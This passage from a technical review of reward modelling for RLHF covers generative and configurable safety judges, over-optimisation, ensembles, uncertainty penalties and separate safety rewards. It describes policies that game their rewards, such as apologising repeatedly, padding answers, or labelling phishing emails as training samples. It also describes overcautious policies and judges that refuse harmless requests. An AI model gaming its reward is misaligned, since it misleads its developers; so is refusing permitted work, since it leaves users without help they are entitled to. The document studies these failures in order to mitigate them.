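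| Reward | AlpacaEval2, policy reasons first | AlpacaEval2, direct answers | WildBench, policy reasons first | MATH-500, policy reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 27.4 | 23.7 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Discriminative score | 33.2 | 30.1 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Preference token after reasoning | 35.8 | 32.3 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Preference token without reasoning | 35.1 | 32.5 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
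| Verdict on every pair | 38.7 | 34.6 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Verdicts against anchors | 39.4 | 35.2 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Verdicts against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 34.8 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

Most of the generative model's advantage disappeared when the reward came from token probabilities. It led the discriminative model by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval2 but trailed it on WildBench, another chat benchmark, and on mathematics. With 3B reward models, its lead on AlpacaEval2 was 0.9 points. Chance alone can move a win rate on 805 prompts by nearly 2 points, so neither lead is convincing.

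Rankings recovered the advantage. With anchors and voting, the AlpacaEval2 score rose from 35.8% to 41.3%, and the gain on WildBench was larger. The extra judgements alone don't explain this. With 3B judges and the same number of judgements, the token-probability method reached at most 32.8% on AlpacaEval2, compared with 36.4% for rankings.

The result is weaker evidence about using a reward model as the only training signal than it first appears. When the policy reasoned before answering, its reward included a bonus of 1 for using the required format, while seven wins added only 0.7. The runs with direct answers had no such bonus. In those runs, the best ranking method gained 2.9 points over token probabilities, and voting gave no benefit on AlpacaEval2. The team also picked the best checkpoint from each run, so the table wouldn't show a decline late in training.

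A discriminative model's scores also define a ranking, and a developer could easily replace them with win counts. The results include no such run, so some of the improvement may come from using ranks and not from the judge's better verdicts. The discriminative model was also trained on far less data than Skywork's V2 models, so these numbers don't show that a generative judge would train a better policy than Skywork-Reward.

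The benchmarks cover only chat, knowledge and reasoning, so the study doesn't test whether rankings make a policy safer. Rankings would not fix a policy that never refuses. Adding a good refusal to the anchors wouldn't help either, because all eight phishing emails would rank below it and their relative rewards would stay the same.

### Better judges that train worse policies

If written reasoning makes a judge more accurate, one would expect it to make the judge better for training too. Raychev and colleagues tested this on creative writing, using generative judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They compared "thinking" judges, which reason in writing before giving a verdict, with "answer-only" judges, which give the verdict at once.

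The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better. It matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. The team used it to label the pairs that trained the smaller judges, then trained the policy with online DPO. The policy wrote two stories, the small judge compared them in both orders, and the pair was dropped if the two verdicts cancelled out.

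Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. With a 4B judge and a 4B policy, the policy's rating peaked at 961 Elo points under the answer-only judge and at 803 under the thinking judge. On the usual Elo scale, a 158-point gap means the higher-rated policy would win about 71% of comparisons.

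The rating of the policy trained with the thinking judge then fell from 803 to 501 by step 460, below that of a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge of the same kind (542). Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern of rise and fall with discriminative models, so a judge that explains its verdicts can still lead to over-optimisation. In a separate experiment, half-trained thinking judges sometimes produced better policies than the more accurate, fully trained ones.

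Online DPO used only the judges' verdicts, so the saturated probabilities that Wang and colleagues found can't be the cause here. Besides differing in whether they reasoned, the answer-only judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning and the thinking judges by GRPO, so the training method may be responsible. The gold judge was also an answer-only model, which may make it more likely to share errors with the answer-only judges and to overrate the policies trained with them. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller check with another judge was inconclusive.

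In the *RRC* runs, removing the judge's reasoning made little consistent difference. Together, the two studies give a developer good reason to compare trained policies before using long judgements. Neither study shows how reasoning affects a judge of harm.

### A judge that reads the safety policy

A developer who wants Skywork-Reward to allow sample phishing emails for staff training has to change its training data and train it again. A model that reads the rules together with the response could follow a new rule at once. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, built such a model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM) reads the conversation, the last response and a written safety policy, which lists forbidden categories and describes each one. It then predicts "safe" or "unsafe" without writing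 any reasoning. Its score is

$$s(x,y,p) = \log\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid x,y,p)}{P(\text{unsafe}\mid x,y,p)}$$

where $p$ is the written policy.

The training combines the two kinds of reward model. A classification loss teaches CSRM to predict the right word, as in a generative model, and a Bradley-Terry loss shapes the score, as in a discriminative one. The Bradley-Terry comparison is unusual, because it can involve one response under two sets of rules instead of two responses:

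$$-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y,p_{\text{lenient}}) - s(x,y,p_{\text{strict}}) - m\big)$$

Here $m$ is the margin that the gap should exceed. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the lenient and strict policies, which would train the opposite of what the text describes.) For the office manager's sample email, CSRM might give a 95% probability of "safe" under rules that allow training material and 40% under rules that forbid all phishing text, for scores of 2.94 and −0.41.

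Language models wrote the lenient and strict rules. For each category, such as violence, they listed specific violations and sorted them by severity, then wrote rules that forbade only the worst one, the worst two, and so on. Such rules don't always follow the intended order of strictness, so Jiang and colleagues tested them on real conversations. They kept a pair of rules only if they could be 95% confident that the stricter rule caught more than 95% of what the more lenient rule caught. Even with no exceptions, that requires at least 59 conversations caught by the more lenient rule. In a manual check of 100 pairs, people agreed with the intended order 85% of the time.

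To make the model follow unfamiliar rules, the team also invented categories for individual conversations, some of which turned a previously safe response into a violation. This helped most on CoSApien, a test with unusual safety policies, where CSRM reached an F1 score of 94.6%, compared with 81.5% without the invented categories and 86.9% for the best existing model in the comparison. F1 combines the share of violations a model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. On BeaverTails, a standard safety dataset, a larger reasoning model scored slightly higher than CSRM, 93.1% to 91.1%.

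CSRM's probabilities are also more trustworthy as scores. Of the responses a model rates 80% likely to be safe, about 80% should be safe. On CoSApien, the typical gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of safe responses was 0.08 for CSRM and between 0.18 and 0.25 for four judges that reason first. This fits the saturation Wang and colleagues measured.

However, the written policy doesn't fully control CSRM. The team took BeaverTails responses that violated a single category and changed the rule for that category.

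| Policy for the violated category | Responses marked unsafe |
|---|---|
| The category is forbidden | 84% |
| The category is missing from the policy | 72% |
| The policy explicitly allows the category | 14% |

Deleting a rule therefore changes little, so a developer who wants to allow something has to explicitly permit it. Jiang and colleagues attribute the remainder to common safety norms that the model learned in training.

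The reward for policy training was CSRM's safety score multiplied by the score of a separate helpfulness model, so CSRM was not the sole training signal. A Mistral 7B model was trained under five written policies, for settings such as film production and language learning. The next table averages the reinforcement learning results over the five policies.

| Source of the safety score | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
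|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B, a safety classifier | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without extra training | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| CSRM | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |

In all five settings, CSRM produced the best combined score, but the untrained Llama judge produced the safer policy. If the safety score is the share of safe answers, unsafe answers were about twice as common with CSRM (19% against 10%). Jiang and colleagues see the policy trained with the Llama judge as overly cautious, and its low helpfulness supports that view. Whether CSRM's greater helpfulness is worth the loss in safety depends on how much harm the extra unsafe answers could do, which the combined score doesn't measure.

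CSRM's test for over-refusal is also indirect, because it measures whether the judge recognises harmless requests rather than how often a trained policy refuses them. The team gave CSRM the word "Sure" followed by a prompt from XSTest and asked whether this counted as unsafe. CSRM had the best F1 score, 94.1%.

Like a generative model, a discriminative model could follow different rules in its prompt if its training data included many policies. Skywork's data don't, so it is unclear whether adding rules to its prompt would work.

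### Written criteria for harm and refusal

RM-OPD also gives a judge explicit safety criteria, but only during training. Su and colleagues trained three judges with GRPO, for mathematics, code and safety, and used them as teachers for a single student judge. The student writes a judgement, and the teacher for that subject computes its own probability for each token. If the teacher's probability is 0.6 and the student's is 0.3, the training signal for that token is $\log(0.6/0.3) \approx +0.69$, which makes the student more likely to write it. The student therefore gets feedback on every token of its reasoning, whereas the reward for RM-R1 depends only on the verdict.

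The teachers are given criteria that the student never receives. Under the safety criteria, they judge what a request really needs and count refusing a harmless but scary-sounding request as a failure. They don't treat a refusal as automatically safer than a limited helpful answer. They rate an answer worse if it refuses but then provides a dangerous method, or if it gives extra operational detail on a harmful topic. These criteria address over-refusal and warnings followed by a phishing email, both of which safety training has produced.

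In one example, a user asks how to destroy an opponent in chess. One response declines and recommends sportsmanship, and the other gives brief strategy advice. A judge trained with ordinary GRPO on all three subjects preferred the refusal, writing that the question had negative intent. The RM-OPD judge interpreted "destroy" as winning and chose the advice.

The benchmark results are less consistent. The table gives the percentage of correct safety judgements for two 7-billion-parameter base models.

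| Safety test | Qwen2.5, before | Qwen2.5, RM-OPD | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, before | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, RM-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 85.1 | 96.8 | 78.3 | 92.0 |
| RewardBench | 82.6 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 84.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 69.8 | 84.0 | 32.7 | 70.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 66.0 | 72.1 | 56.8 | 68.1 |
| RMB, pairwise | 78.4 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 72.2 |
| RMB, best-of-n | 61.5 | 56.0 | 45.3 | 54.3 |

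The DeepSeek version improved on all six tests, but the Qwen version got worse on both RMB tests, which often reward guidance over a bare refusal. The decline appeared when the team combined safety with the other subjects. The Qwen teacher trained only on the safety pairs scored 79.0% and 65.2% on the two RMB tests, slightly above the base model. This suggests that the decline didn't come from the safety pairs alone, although pairs that contrast refusals with compliance may explain the older Skywork models' results.

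Long mathematics judgements can crowd out safety. In the DeepSeek version, mathematics produced 63% of the tokens and safety 15%, although they had about the same number of prompts. Su and colleagues corrected for this by giving each subject equal weight. Without the correction, accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 fell from 70.2% to 64.0%.

The criteria show how to describe good safety judgements, and the benchmarks show some improvement in making them. But no policy was trained on the finished judge, so neither shows how a policy would behave after thousands of updates.

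### What the written reasons are worth

The chess example shows an advantage of written judgements. Skywork-Reward would give the refusal and the advice one score each, and a developer who saw the wrong response score higher would have to guess why. The judge's text points to its misreading of "destroy", so the developer can look for other requests with the same problem or correct the criteria.

But the judge's written reasoning may not be the real reason for its verdict. Wang and colleagues warn in their reward hacking survey that judges trained only on outcomes may reach correct scores through unsound reasoning. A judge could learn that refusals usually win and then write a plausible argument for whichever response refuses. Its verdicts would earn full reward on most harmful requests, and a developer who read those judgements would find little wrong with them. The developer would learn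 more from its judgements on requests like the office manager's, where the refusal should lose.

Generative judges can also be misled by superficial cues, so writing out a judgement doesn't make the reward safe to optimise. According to the survey, a policy trained on an AI judge's preferences can learn to exploit that judge's blind spots and biases. Jiang and colleagues didn't specifically study how a policy might exploit CSRM, but they note that written rules leave room for answers that give the user what they asked for without literally breaking a rule. For example, a policy could learn to label every phishing email it writes as a training sample.

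A generative judge may have learned its errors from the same data as the discriminative model it replaces. Of RM-OPD's 24,885 safety pairs, 5,915 came from Skywork's selection of WildGuardMix data and another 10,214 came from WildGuardMix itself. If both models misjudge the same disguised requests, switching from Skywork-Reward to the judge would use millions of extra tokens per training step without correcting those errors.

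## Ways to limit over-optimisation with a single reward model

Since a different kind of judge may repeat the same errors, a developer might prefer to keep the learned preference score and make it harder to exploit. The developer can stop training early, lower the score where the reward model's estimates are uncertain, train a reward model that gives fewer extreme scores, or update the reward model as the policy changes. None of these options adds a second objective. Even an ensemble of reward models doesn't, because they all estimate the same preferences and training uses one combined score.

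### Stopping early or capping the divergence

The simplest method is to save the policy at regular intervals and keep a version from before the decline. A developer can also end the run when the KL divergence passes a limit, or raise the KL coefficient, which Gao and colleagues found works much like stopping early.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues tested the KL penalty in a version of Gao's experiment with open models. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They flipped a quarter of the preference labels to simulate disagreement between annotators. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation required a KL coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then gained significantly less gold reward.

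A developer without a gold reward needs another way to find the stopping point. One option is to score the saved policies with a second reward model, as Bai and colleagues did with one trained on the other half of their comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) show why this check can be too optimistic. They pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them picked the best of $n$ answers, reward models built on the same pretrained network scored its choices much higher than the other reward models did. Sharing training data can also hide over-optimisation. A separate language model that had never seen the preference data detected more of it than a large evaluator trained on the same data.

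The second reward model should therefore have a different pretrained network and different labels, which rules out most relatives of Skywork-Reward for a run against Skywork-Reward. For safety training, the developer should also test refusals and harmful responses directly. The figures in this example are invented:

| Training step | Score used in training | Independent reward model | Harmful responses | Refusals of safe prompts |
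|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30% | 1% |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14% | 3% |
| 400 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 9% | 6% |
| 600 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 8% | 15% |
| 800 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 8% | 27% |

The independent reward model's score peaks at step 600. But between steps 400 and 600, refusals of safe prompts more than double while harmful responses fall by only one point, so most developers would choose step 400. Picking the best of many saved policies is a mild form of best-of-n, so the developer should confirm the choice on new prompts.

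Some warning signs take almost no effort to track. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. A developer could plot the frequency of apologies in the same way. Disagreement between reward models is another sign. In Coste's experiments without label noise, the variance among five reward models almost tripled when the policy trained on their average score. Neither team proposed a stopping rule based on these signs, so a developer would have to choose the thresholds.

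Stopping early also leaves the reward model's errors in place, and harmful requests may need an earlier stopping point than ordinary prompts.

### Combining several reward models

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data. Only the random seed differed, which changed the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. If $r_i$ is the score from member $i$ and $k$ is the number of members, the three ways they combined the scores are

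$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\mathrm{pen}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The last one subtracts a multiple of the variance, so it lowers the score when the members disagree.

Suppose a user asks for a phishing email inside a novel, and the policy writes three different chapters. The table uses $\lambda = 0.5$, which worked best in Coste's best-of-n experiments.

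| Chapter | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the scam without a usable email | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Contains a working email | 8, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 2.2 | 0 | −2.08 |
| Contains a working email and opens with an apology | 4.0, 4.2, 3.8, 4.1, 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.99 |

One of the five reward models overrates the plain working email so badly that the email's mean score rises above the safe chapter's. Using the minimum score or penalising variance corrects this. But all five models overrate the email with the apology, so it scores highest under every rule.

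In Coste's experiments, ensembles improved the final gold reward of best-of-n by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. Best-of-n did not over-optimise up to 12,500 samples when it used the ensemble's minimum reward or penalised variance across the ensemble, but it still did with the mean reward and noisy labels. Under PPO, the two conservative rules reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward.

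Before comparing members' scores, a developer has to put them on a common scale, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the zero point. If one member happens to subtract 10 from every answer to a prompt, the minimum always comes from that member, and the other four have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty to the loss for each pair:

$$-\log\sigma(r_c - r_r) + \eta\,(r_c + r_r)^2$$

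where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers and $\eta$ is small. The penalty pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero.

Their results with human preference data are less encouraging than Coste's. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest reward models, the average single model achieved a win rate of 85.3% over the starting policy. An ensemble that shared one pretrained network reached 87.3%, and one whose five members were pretrained separately reached 90%. The more diverse ensemble also did better in reinforcement learning, but the policies still learned to produce features that every member overrated. They wrote more lists, doubled the length of their summaries and copied longer passages from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims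 that could be wrong.

The reward models in an ensemble share such blind spots because they are trained on the same data. If no comparison covers a phishing email inside a novel, and polished fiction usually wins in similar examples, the models may all extrapolate from those examples and score the email highly. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the border between two classes but underestimated it far from the training data, which is where optimisation takes the policy.

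Correlated errors also limit how much a larger ensemble can help. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.8, averaging five members removes only 16% of the error variance, and even a very large ensemble can't remove more than 20%. An ensemble of Skywork's V2 models would combine two families of pretrained networks, which should help somewhat, but all of them were trained on the same pairs.

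### Cheaper and finer estimates of uncertainty

Five 8-billion-parameter reward models need about five times the memory and computation of one. A shared-backbone ensemble avoids most of this increase by putting several scoring layers on one network. For a network with 4,096-number representations, each additional layer has only about 4,000 weights. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared one reward model, three full reward models and three scoring layers on one network, all with 1.3 billion parameters per network. The version with three scoring layers reduced the over-optimisation seen with standard PPO. The team used three members because they understood Coste and colleagues to have found no gain from a fourth, although that study reports a noticeable gap between three and four.

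Sharing a backbone provides little diversity, though. If the network represents a harmful chapter and a harmless one almost identically, no scoring layer can separate them. A compromise is to give each ensemble member its own small trainable matrices inside the shared network, using a technique called LoRA. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports a comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than separate scoring layers.

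A Bayesian reward model replaces the scoring layer's fixed weights with a probability distribution over weights. If $h$ is the network's representation of an answer, and the weights have mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the score has mean $m^\top h$ and variance $h^\top \Sigma h$. The variance is large when $h$ points in a direction that the comparisons rarely covered. If $h$ has 4,096 entries, computing the variance takes about 17 million extra multiplications per answer, which is negligible compared with running the network.

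Whatever the source of the uncertainty, a developer has to decide how strongly to penalise it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive Coste's three rules from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

The result approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. For the plain working email, $\beta = 1$ gives 0.87, while the variance penalty gave −2.08, even though no member scored the email below 0. The variance penalty can give a result below every member's score because a score far above the mean increases the variance as much as one equally far below it.

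Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL coefficient as $\beta$, so that developers don't have to tune $\lambda$ separately. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01, which would give $\lambda = 50$ instead of the 0.1 to 0.5 they used. At $\lambda = 50$, even the safe chapter, on which the five reward models almost agree, would lose a full point. Hahami and colleagues also allow for two separate coefficients, which seems wiser in this case. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show which option produces a better policy.

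Other recent methods estimate the uncertainty differently. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each answer's score before best-of-n selects the highest-scoring answer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose internal representations lie far from those of the starting policy's answers. Such a distance penalty would miss a harmful chapter that resembles ordinary fiction, and could penalise a good refusal written in an unusual style.

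*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to GRPO. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip. Of the four answers, a good short one scores 8, but a padded one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20 and raises the average to 9. GRPO then gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66.

One method uses a reward model that predicts a range for each reward as well as a single value. The method adjusts the ranges on held-out data until the desired share of true rewards, for example 90%, falls inside them. Answers with wide ranges then count for less in the GRPO update. The method requires numerical ratings, whereas Skywork's training data consist of comparisons.

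The 90% guarantee holds on average, for answers that resemble the held-out data. If harmful chapters make up 0.1% of the answers, all of them could fall outside their predicted ranges without violating the guarantee. It may also stop holding as training moves the policy's answers away from the held-out data. Pan and colleagues also prove a guarantee for individual answers, but it holds only in the limit of unlimited calibration data and assumes that the reward model's predicted ranges are accurate, which they aren't where the model is confidently wrong.

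*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) also discounts rewards on which annotators disagree. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but the experiments used small grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial annotators, not language models. The method assumes that large reward errors come with high uncertainty. That assumption fails in cases like the phishing email with an apology, which five reward models confidently overrated.

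### A reward model with fewer extreme scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, look for the cause of over-optimisation inside the reward model. They identify the main source as excessive variation in the length of the vectors that represent the answers. The connection to the score follows from the linear scoring layer:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h = \|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta$$

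where $w$ is the layer's weight vector, $h$ is the answer's representation, $\|h\|$ is its length (the hidden-state norm), and $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. If two representations point in the same direction and one is seven times as long, its score is seven times as large, such as 14 instead of 2.

The Bradley-Terry loss encourages longer vectors, because it keeps falling as the score gap between a correctly ranked pair widens, and lengthening the vectors is an easy way to widen that gap. On unfamiliar answers, an unusually long vector can then produce an extreme score that has little to do with quality.

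Hong and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero. Eisenstein applies a similar penalty to each pair separately, to make ensemble members comparable. If a batch contains one pair with scores of 3 and 1 and another with scores of 14 and −1, the sum is 17, so Hong's penalty pushes the scores down. It can shrink the outlier because lowering the 14 to 5 would raise that pair's Bradley-Terry loss by only about 0.002. But scores of 14 and −14 also sum to zero, so the penalty does not rule out extreme scores.

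With high-quality data, the method outperformed the best 8-billion-parameter reward models by more than 5% on complex preference tasks. The team then trained a policy with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the policy's win rate rose by 7% while its answers became 40% shorter. This is encouraging because policies often exploit a preference for long answers.

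The penalty may help less under GRPO than under RLOO, because RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does, so extreme scores affect it directly. With either algorithm, the penalty makes errors less extreme but doesn't correct how the answers are ranked.

### Updating the reward model during training

Retraining the reward model on new human comparisons during a run should help, but it is slow and expensive. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose R2M, a cheaper method that updates the reward model without new labels. They tested it with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

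R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's internal representation of each answer. A small attention module extracts information from this representation and mixes it with the one the scoring layer normally uses. The module's share of the mix grows from zero to at most 40% in the experiments with a Llama policy. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trains the module and the scoring layer on these preference pairs. For two 8-billion-parameter models, the module has about 34 million weights, so the updates take little compute.

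The table gives win rates for policies trained with GRPO. The chat results use an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy with the Skywork model, and the summarisation results use a smaller policy and reward model.

| Reward model | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.6% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 32.6% | 75.2% |
| Trained further before reinforcement learning | 34.3% | 66.3% |
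| Only the scoring layer updated | 33.9% | 67.0% |
| R2M | 39.4% | 81.0% |

R2M performed best on both tasks, while the two simpler updates improved chat slightly but made summarisation considerably worse. The Skywork model's accuracy on 1,024 held-out comparisons also rose from 72.3% to 78.6% after training with the Llama policy. The improvement is somewhat surprising because the new pairs came from the model's own scores, and it suggests that the policy's representations contain useful information.

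Huang and colleagues illustrate over-optimisation with a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The policy exploited this by apologising repeatedly until training collapsed. They give no figures for this case and do not show that R2M would have prevented it.

R2M may not correct a reward model that favours harmful answers. Suppose a phishing email that opens with an apology gets the highest score in its group of answers, and a plain refusal gets the lowest. R2M would record the email as preferred and train the reward model to widen the gap. Huang and colleagues found that exploitative and normal answers differ in the policy's internal representations. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploitative answers and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two kinds. R2M could in principle use this difference, but its training pairs don't show which kind people would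 prefer. Human labels for even a few of these answers would provide that information.

R2M's loss also includes a term meant to separate nearly equal scores. It standardises the eight scores for a prompt, converts them to probabilities and minimises their entropy. As in GRPO, standardising removes the scores' scale, so the term mainly affects the shape of their distribution. Eight evenly spaced scores have an entropy of 1.70, while one high score above seven equal ones has an entropy of 1.06. The term therefore favours groups in which one answer stands out, even if it does so because of a blind spot. Removing the term lowered the chat win rate by 2 points in runs with RLOO, so the term helped on ordinary prompts.

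### Tests on safety data

Most of this evidence comes from general helpfulness:

| Study | Method | Preferences or tasks tested | Safety preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | KL penalty, ensembles | General instructions | No |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Ensembles | Helpful dialogue, summaries | No |
| Pan and colleagues | Uncertainty weights for GRPO | HelpSteer, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF | Yes |
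| Hong and colleagues | Penalty on the sum of scores | General preferences and chat | Not in the headline results |
| Huang and colleagues | R2M | Chat, summaries | No |

Pan and colleagues report better-calibrated reward models, less reward hacking and better policies than with plain GRPO across their three datasets. Eisenstein and colleagues used only the helpfulness comparisons from Bai and colleagues' data.

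Robustness on general data doesn't necessarily carry over to safety. *reWordBench* (2025) describes a reward model given extra training to score paraphrases consistently. The model became more robust to altered inputs in general, but not on the safety subset, probably because its training data, HelpSteer2, contain no explicit safety examples.

Uncertainty penalties could increase over-refusal. Suppose an office manager asks for a sample phishing email for staff training. Five reward models all give a refusal a score of 1, but they score the helpful answer 4, 4, 3, 0 and −1. The helpful answer has the higher mean score, 2 to 1. But its score is −1 under the minimum and −0.2 under the variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$, so the refusal scores higher under both rules. Refusals resemble each other and may be easy for reward models to score, while reward models are likely to disagree on borderline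 requests. A developer can check for this before training by scoring refusals and helpful answers to XSTest's safe prompts under each rule.

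## What a second reward signal adds

Early stopping, ensembles and reward model updates all still use one preference score to train for both safety and helpfulness. If that score is too high for refusals, or for a phishing email inside a novel, a developer can add a second signal that measures, for example, harm alone or needless refusal. It is hard to tell whether this works better than one good preference score, because most studies change the labels or the prompts along with the reward.

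### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

The most direct test is in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, which introduces a training recipe called TARS. The team first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lightly on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, then trained it with GRPO on 2,000 prompts. The source of each prompt determined whether it counted as harmful or harmless, and the harmless ones included requests that only sound dangerous. The reward was

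$$r = f\cdot\begin{cases} r_s & \text{for a harmful prompt}\\ \sigma\big(\mathrm{GRM}(x,y)\big) & \text{for a harmless prompt}\end{cases} \qquad r_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m < 0.1\\ 1-m & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the response has the required reasoning format and 0 otherwise. A moderation service scores the final answer for several kinds of harm, such as violence and hate, and $m$ is the highest of these scores. GRM is a discriminative reward model for general preferences, and $\sigma$ maps its score to between 0 and 1.

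In early runs, the team used only harmful prompts and the safety reward $r_s$. The reward quickly reached its maximum while the responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. The next table shows why, using invented harm scores and one of the paper's example prompts, which asks how to make a Molotov cocktail.

| Answer | Highest harm score $m$ | Safety reward |
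|---|---|---|
| A refusal that explains the danger | 0.03 | 1 |
| "I'm sorry" | 0.00 | 1 |
| "Cocktails are sweet" | 0.01 | 1 |
| An empty answer | 0.00 | 1 |
| A vague description | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Full instructions | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The first four answers get the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor careful reasoning over a two-word answer. Once all eight answers in a group tie like this, every advantage is zero, and the reward does nothing to restore the reasoning.

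The team tried two remedies. One kept the safety reward for harmful prompts and added harmless prompts scored by GRM. The other used GRM to score the harmful prompts. The team plotted how often each policy resisted attacks against how often it answered the safe XSTest prompts, and the two remedies gave nearby curves. Combining them, so that GRM scored both harmless and harmful prompts, shifted the curve but gave an equivalent trade-off. Apart from the format check, this combination seems to train only on a single reward model.

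Separate rewards covered a wider range of trade-offs between safety and helpfulness than GRM. By changing the share of harmful prompts, which ran from 10% to 90% in the main experiments, a developer could push the policy further towards safety at the expense of helpfulness. GRM probably allowed less of this because it partly rewards helpfulness even on harmful prompts. In presenting its reward design, the paper describes separate rewards as more effective than a single preference reward, but the detailed comparison mainly shows that they cover a wider range.

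TARS is only partial evidence against training on a single reward model. The run that collapsed used a harm classifier that gives every refusal the maximum score, which is a much cruder signal than a preference score. The preference model did about as well as the split wherever their ranges overlapped. These results come from one small policy and one preference model, so a different reward model could do better or worse.

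Separate rewards also depend on sorting the prompts correctly. If the office manager's request for a sample phishing email is labelled harmful, only the moderation score counts, and a refusal gets full reward regardless of what the manager needed. The split moves the difficult judgement from the reward model to whoever labels the prompts. Because each answer gets only one of the two scores, GRM can't correct the moderation service's errors on harmful prompts.

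### Several scores from one network

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, scored every answer for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. A small RoBERTa network learned to predict the four scores, and GRPO used their average as the reward. The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on adversarial prompts, without a KL penalty. Of the four scores, safety improved the most at every model size, rising from 0.42 to 0.70 for the smallest model.

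For comparison, the team trained a network that predicted only the combined score and used it to train the smallest policy again. Safety reached 0.72 instead of 0.70, meaningfulness fell by 0.02, and the policy refused a little more often than necessary. Li and colleagues conclude that the four scores kept a better balance.

Differences of 0.02 are too small to support that conclusion without repeated runs, and there is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Both networks aim at the same number, because the average of four expected ratings equals the expected average rating. With enough data they would give identical rewards, so any difference in the policies comes from prediction errors or chance. The learned reward model also scored the trained policies, so the results can't show whether either policy exploited its errors. (The published averages for the smallest model are slightly off too: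 its four scores after training average 0.65, not the 0.66 in the paper.)

With separate scores, a developer can see which quality is getting worse and adjust the weight of each. If a policy refuses too much, the developer can raise the weight of actionability without collecting new comparisons.

### A cost with a limit

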